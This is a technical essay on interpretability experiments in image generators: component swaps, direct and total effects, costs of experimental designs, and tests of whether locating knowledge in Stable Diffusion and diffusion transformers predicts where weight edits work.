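Swapping a component measures its total effect if the later layers recompute, but only its direct effect if every other component is frozen at its receiver value. The two effects can differ greatly, especially for early layers.

Suppose a network has 28 identical layers, and each adds 10% of its input to that input, which multiplies it by 1.1. A change of 1 in the first layer's output grows to 1.1²⁷, or about 13.1, by the end, while a change of 1 in the last layer's output stays at 1. The first layer seems to control the whole picture only because every later layer computes on its output.

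This growth also occurs in real generators. Bau and his co-authors made the same small change to the door units at many locations in the fourth layer, and its effect grew through the following layers until it peaked at the twelfth. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that removing a single early block from a diffusion transformer could make generation fail completely. Compressing a single block did much less damage per parameter saved, 0.23 on average compared with 1.18 for removal. An early block may well hold essential information, but its large total effect doesn't show that it specialises in layout or any other property.

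Total effects can also be smaller than direct ones. In the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, they were smaller for most prompts and layers, because later layers counteracted the change. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct.

To isolate the direct effect in the 28-layer example, we would fix what each later layer adds to its value from the receiver's run. A change of 1 in any layer's output would then reach the end as a change of 1, so early layers would no longer have an advantage. This only works if the change can bypass the later layers. In diffusion transformers it can, because residual connections add each layer's output to its input. In a GAN whose layers form a single chain, freezing the next layer's output blocks the change completely, so the direct effect is zero whatever the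 layer does.

Freezing also makes the pictures less realistic. If an early layer has its value from the bus's run while the later layers have theirs from the koala's, the combination is off-distribution. In a diffusion model, the change also passes to later denoising steps. If we freeze the later noise estimates as well and use deterministic DDIM, each step is a fixed linear calculation, so the final grid is the receiver's grid plus a scaled copy of the one change in the noise estimate. The result might be the original koala with a faint pattern over it, and we would learn little from it about how the model draws a bus.

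A less drastic option is to freeze one later component, or a small group, and repeat the swap. If replacing layer 5 moves the koala 20 pixels, but only 8 pixels when layer 10 is frozen, the other 12 pixels depend on layer 10's response. Each component frozen requires one more picture, and most of the network still recomputes.

### What the remedies cost

Several designs can reveal effects that single swaps miss. The table lists how many pictures each design needs for one receiver-donor pair, including the receiver's picture and a picture with every component replaced.

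| Design | What it measures | 10 components | 28 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single swaps | Total effects | 12 | 30 |
| Single swaps in both directions | Total effects, and effects without interactions | 22 | 58 |
| Single and pairwise swaps | Interactions between two components | 57 | 408 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | A division of the joint effect among the components | 182 | 542 |
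| Full factorial | All interactions | 1,024 | 268,435,456 |

A full factorial design tries every combination of receiver and donor values. The tutorial *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026) calls these designs the most efficient use of data and the best way to infer interactions. They are practical for the latent, the class embedding and perhaps a few other components, but the number of pictures doubles with each added component.

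Fractional designs test only some of the combinations, so some effects can be mistaken for others. Suppose an experimenter tests components A, B and C with four pictures, and swaps C only when A and B are both swapped or both left alone. An effect of C then looks exactly like an interaction between A and B.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) proposes fractional designs for testing vision models with generated pictures, and gives an example with five factors and eight settings. Eight settings are too few to separate all five single effects from the pairwise interactions, and a standard design that does so needs 16.

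For an independent input, swapping in both directions gives the total-effect index and the first-order index, which is the share of the variance due to that input alone. In the example with the product term, the latent's total-effect index is 0.93 and its first-order index is 9/14, or 0.64. The difference of 0.29 is the share of the variance due to the latent's interaction with the class.

Precise estimates of these indices can take many runs. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) used 25,000 rows of settings for a model with 17 parameters. Two basic sets of 25,000 runs, plus one more set for each parameter, make 475,000 runs. An image generator that takes three seconds per picture would need more than 16 days to do them all, although a rough ranking needs far fewer runs.

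For heads and layers, which aren't independent, the two directions don't give shares of the variance, but they still test for necessity and sufficiency.

Shapley values divide a joint effect among the components. An experimenter swaps the components one after another, records how much each adds, and averages each component's contribution over all possible orders. In the example with the product term, swapping z first adds 13 and swapping it after c adds 14 − 5 = 9, so its Shapley value is 11. The value for c is 3, and the two add up to 14. In Qwen-Image, the number of heads it took to turn an apple into a banana depended on the order in which they were transplanted. Averaging over orders avoids relying on one arbitrary order, but it would also hide this effect.

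Shapley values also can't distinguish the two extreme cases. For Y = zc, each input gets half the effect. Two redundant heads also get half each, even though swapping either head alone doesn't change the output, while swapping either z or c does. In text-to-image models, researchers have used these values to credit the people who supplied training data. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes the amount of computation as the main difficulty, since exact values require retraining the model on many subsets of the data. Swapping components only requires generating more pictures.

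Testing every pair of 448 attention heads means testing 100,128 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduces the number of tests by first removing the components already known to matter and then testing which of the others have become more important. With one known set of important components, this takes roughly two rounds of single swaps. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, the method scored 0.941 at separating known backup heads from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

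Another approach is to switch off many random subsets of components and fit a linear model with one coefficient per component. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) report in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* that earlier work needed 100,000 runs to explain one prediction of an image classifier, and that diffusion models are much slower to run. They instead approximated the coefficients from gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass. But a linear model leaves out interactions between components, and a gradient describes small changes better than complete replacements.

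Gradients are more reliable as a way to choose what to test. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used them to rank the components of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by their estimated effect on an attribute. Intervening on the top-ranked components then changed the attribute in the generated pictures. This confirms that those components affect the attribute as a group, though a gradient can still overlook a component whose role another can take over.

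### When single swaps are enough

Statisticians have long criticised designs that change one factor at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against them. Suppose every input ranges from −1 to 1, and an experimenter starts with all of them at 0 and varies one at a time. All the points tested lie inside a ball that just touches the sides of the space. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of the square. With ten inputs, it fills only 0.25% of the space, so the design leaves the rest of the possible combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016).

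This is a strong objection to an experiment whose only receiver is a koala. It doesn't apply in the same way to a swap score, which averages over many random receivers. Each receiver is a new starting point, so the experiment samples the whole range of ordinary inputs even though each swap changes only one input. The total-effect index includes interactions, so single swaps can identify independent inputs that don't matter. For the same reason, a high total doesn't measure an input's separate contribution.

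They also work well as a first step when few components matter, which *The future of sensitivity analysis* describes as very often the case. Suppose an experimenter screens the 28 blocks of a diffusion transformer with 30 pictures per pair and finds four that matter. A full factorial design on those four needs 16 pictures, but the screen has already produced five of them. The total is therefore 41 pictures per pair, compared with about 268 million for a full factorial design on all 28 blocks.

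Blocks aren't independent, so the other 24 might still include backups. The experimenter can check by replacing all 24 at once, which takes one more picture. If there are no backups, the picture should change very little, and replacing only the four important blocks should have nearly the same effect as replacing all 28. If replacing the four doesn't have nearly the same effect, the other 24 contain something the single swaps missed.

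## Does a located part pass the test of editing?

A swap changes a component's value in one generation, while an edit changes the generator's weights and so affects every later picture. If swaps have correctly located the part that controls an attribute, editing that part alone should change the attribute and little else, and the same edit elsewhere should have less effect on the attribute. Most published tests check whether the attribute changed, but fewer check what else changed or whether editing another part would have worked as well. The tests mainly cover styles, objects and facts, and hardly cover layout at all.

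### Tracing and rewriting Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues took both steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their tracing method damages a key phrase in the prompt and then restores one layer at a time. They applied it to 70 U-Net layers, using 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. A layer counted as a site for an attribute if restoring it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the original caption above a threshold. To set the threshold, they asked people to judge restored pictures for ten captions per attribute.

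The sites lay in many parts of the U-Net and differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back the style but not the object, colour or action. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only the action. Most cross-attention layers restored little, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

In another test, they restored a single convolutional layer and replaced the whole prompt with noise in every later cross-attention layer. This could still bring the object back, so the restored activations must already have contained information about the object. The test doesn't show that the information originated in that layer.

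They also traced the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into the conditioning. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP (a small network that processes each token separately). For all four attributes, the only site that restored the picture was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the key phrase. This site may stand out partly because it is so close to the damaged input that all the later layers can use the repaired value.

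Basu and colleagues then edited this layer's output matrix, W. To replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, for example, they chose the W that minimises

Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, kᵢ is the vector that W receives for the old phrase in one caption, and vᵢ is what W₀ outputs for the new phrase. The second term penalises large changes to the matrix, which would affect other concepts. A formula gives the solution, so an edit takes less than a second.

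With single numbers in place of matrices, the solution is (λW₀ + vk)/(λ + k²). If W₀ = 1, k = 2, v = 6 and λ = 1, the new W is 13/5, or 2.6. The output for the old phrase moves from 2 to 5.2, most of the way to the target of 6.

| Edit | CLIP similarity to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating outdated facts, such as who is president | The old answer | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Updating outdated facts | The new answer | 0.22 | 0.29 |
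| Removing 50 artists' styles at once | The artists' names | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The same kind of edit in the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder left the pictures largely unchanged. This control shows that the edit worked better at the located layer than at the alternatives. But Basu and colleagues did not apply the edit to the sites they had found in the U-Net, where several layers would need editing and many contain non-linear operations that rule out such a simple formula.

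The edits had little effect on related concepts. After an edit that removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still imitate Monet. But the edits didn't completely remove a concept from the model. After the Eiffel Tower edit, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. The edit had changed what the model produced for the words "Eiffel Tower", but the U-Net could still draw the tower.

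### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that the single site in the text encoder did not carry over to two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. SD-XL uses two CLIP-type text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses the T5 language model. DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong site either.

They therefore tried another method, similar to the P+ experiment that gave different U-Net layers different prompts. They gave most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few adjacent layers "a painting". They moved this window of layers through the network and chose the position where the picture least resembled the original prompt. For facts, they chose the position where the picture most resembled the new answer. They also looked for the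 smallest window that worked.

| Model | Tracing in the text encoder | Tracing in the U-Net | Cross-attention layers given a new prompt | Editing those layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One site | Many sites | 2 of 16 | Worked |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One site | Many sites | 3 of 16 | Worked |
| SD-XL | No single site | About 5% of layers | 3 to 5 of 70 | Worked |
| DeepFloyd | No single site | No strong site | 3, depending on the prompt | Failed |

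In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the window for objects and facts started at layer 6, and the window for style at layer 8. OpenJourney, a model with a similar architecture and additional training, had the same windows. In DeepFloyd, the location varied even within one kind of knowledge. The window started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president.

Tracing found most cross-attention layers unimportant in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the new method found that two such layers could control style in version 1.5. Both results can be right if a style depends on several layers at once, because tracing tests whether restoring one layer is sufficient and the new method tests whether a few layers are necessary.

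Five people checked the new method on 132 pairs of pictures, rating how much the attribute had changed from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The headline result is that 92.58% of ratings confirmed an effect, but this includes every rating above 1. Only about 53% were 4 or 5, and the results varied by attribute:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 38% | 14% |
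| Object | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Fact | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Edits at the located layers nearly always affected style but usually didn't remove it. The raters saw only pictures from the chosen windows, so their ratings don't show how much better those windows were than others.

Basu and colleagues then edited the key and value matrices in the chosen layers with a formula like the earlier one. The edits changed styles, objects and facts in every model except DeepFloyd, where they produced meaningless pictures. They probably failed there because the formula changes the response to only the last token in the key phrase. In CLIP's text encoder, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the last one can summarise the phrase. In T5, which DeepFloyd uses, tokens also receive information from later ones, and other tokens also carry the concept. An edit can therefore fail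 because the method is unsuitable, even if the location is right.

To check for side effects, the researchers generated pictures from 320 everyday prompts. The average CLIP similarity (here multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. The edited models still followed ordinary prompts, but CLIP similarity can't show whether the layout stayed the same.

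### Locating knowledge in diffusion transformers

Zarei and colleagues extended this approach to three diffusion transformers: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. They covered 1,108 artistic styles and smaller sets of celebrities, copyrighted characters, places, animals and unsafe content. Instead of trying every window, they ranked the blocks by attention contribution, which measures how much a prompt token adds to an image token:

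contribution = ‖ Σ over heads (attention weight × value vector × output matrix) ‖

Unlike an attention map, this includes the value vector.

They then tested the top-ranked blocks by giving them a neutral prompt. Four blocks were enough for most artists' styles in PixArt-α, but some styles needed many more. In FLUX, changing only two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α.

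Simple, abstract styles tended to need fewer blocks than detailed or heavily textured ones. The evidence for this is limited, because it came from asking GPT-4o to compare lists of artists, along with some example pictures.

Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through every window of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α:

| How the six blocks were chosen | Drop in CLIP similarity | Drop in style similarity |
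|---|---|---|
| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best of 28 windows | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The ranking achieved about 85% of the best window's effect with far less computation. The comparison would be more informative if it included the average window, which would show how much of the drop any six blocks could cause.

To test a more permanent edit, they retrained only five of the 28 blocks in PixArt-α to make it forget an artist's style, and repeated this for 30 artists. This removed the styles about as well as retraining the whole model, preserved related concepts better and used about 30% less memory. However, retraining any five blocks leaves the other 23 unchanged, and that alone might preserve related concepts. Showing that the location mattered would require a comparison with retraining five other blocks.

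### Steering eight components

Yamamoto and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the generator's activations partway through denoising. They then used gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 components affected an answer, such as "red door" or "blue door". The components were MLPs, attention biases and the separate contributions of attention heads through image and text tokens.

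They first tested the ranking by generating two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, and copying the outputs of the top-ranked components from one run to the other at every step. Copying the top eight changed the attribute in 65% of cases on average, compared with 9% for eight random components. With 32 components, the rates were 86% and 12.5%. The test used 16 pairs of prompts for each of five attributes.

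A successful swap doesn't show that a component is specific to the attribute. The MLP in the first block, for example, ranked highly for every attribute, so it seems to matter for image generation in general. To test specificity, they trained a LoRA, a small adjustment to a model's weights, to steer the picture towards a new attribute. They attached it to only eight components at a time and compared three sets. For each set and each change, they generated 200 pictures, and another model judged whether the attribute was present:

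| Intended change | Eight random components | Top eight for another attribute | Top eight for this attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 9.5% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Dry to wet | 4.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| Vivid colours to greyscale | 0.0% | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| Photograph to oil painting | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59.5% |
| Average | 8.1% | 16.9% | 34.4% |

The random set shows how often the same training succeeds with eight arbitrary components. Each random component was the same kind as one in the target set. This makes the comparison fairer because an MLP has many more weights than a single attention head, so a set with more MLPs might be easier to steer regardless of where they were.

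The set for another attribute controls for general importance. Its components also affect the picture strongly, but the ranking linked them to the main subject rather than to a target attribute such as the colour of the door. If the target set had beaten only the random set, it might have done so because its components matter for everything. Yamamoto and colleagues chose the main subject because its top eight components overlapped least with the target sets.

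The results suggest that the target components are somewhat specific to their attribute, since they worked about twice as often as those for another attribute. The difference is clear for greyscale and oil painting, but it is only 8.5 percentage points for the blue door and 5.5 for the wet subject, each about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the pictures as independent. Some successes would probably have occurred without steering, because up to a fifth of the unsteered pictures already had the new attribute.

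The test doesn't establish that little else changed. In a separate experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues compared steering methods when each changed the picture by the same amount overall, but here they used one fixed strength for all three sets. The target components may have succeeded more often partly because they changed the pictures more. The success rate also doesn't show whether the door stayed in the same place when it turned blue.

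### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Research on language models gives a reason for caution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used the corrupt-and-restore method on prompts such as "Paris is located in". They then edited the weights at one of nine layers to make the model give a false answer, using a method called ROME. They scored each edit as

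(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are for the false answer. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of it.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

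Part of the explanation is that the edits worked at almost every layer tested. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also makes a successful edit weak evidence of where a fact is located, since an edit at layer 6 could override a fact even when tracing placed it in layers 16 to 20.

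One reply is that tracing identifies which activations carry the information in normal use, while editing identifies which weights can change the output. For example, suppose the strength of a style is a + b, where a is 5 for Van Gogh and b is always 0. Swapping b between pictures has no effect, so tracing finds that b plays no part in the style. But changing the weights so that b becomes −5 removes the style.

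Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing would predict editing success better if the two tasks were more alike. In one variant, they damaged the prompt as in tracing and edited the model to restore the correct answer. The tracing results were then somewhat related to the edit's success, but adding them to the choice of layer still explained at most about 3% more of the variance. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to study how models store facts, but not a guide to where to edit them.

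The reply supports tracing but weakens the case for using editing to test location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given location in a language model. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as adjusting the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

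No one appears to have repeated the test by Hase and colleagues, which compares tracing and editing results prompt by prompt at each layer, in an image generator. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, edits worked only at the layer that tracing had identified, which seems to be a counterexample to their finding. But that comparison averages over prompts, and tracing gave the same layer for every attribute, so it can't show whether differences in tracing between prompts predict differences in editing. The U-Net looks more like GPT-J, since edits worked in cross-attention layers even though tracing had found most such layers unimportant.

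The steering test is the best evidence that location matters for editing an image generator, since random components succeeded only 8% of the time. But it doesn't contradict Wang and Veitch, because Yamamoto and colleagues trained each adjustment for a fixed 200 steps and didn't search for the best edit. With longer training or a stronger adjustment, random components might work as well as located ones.
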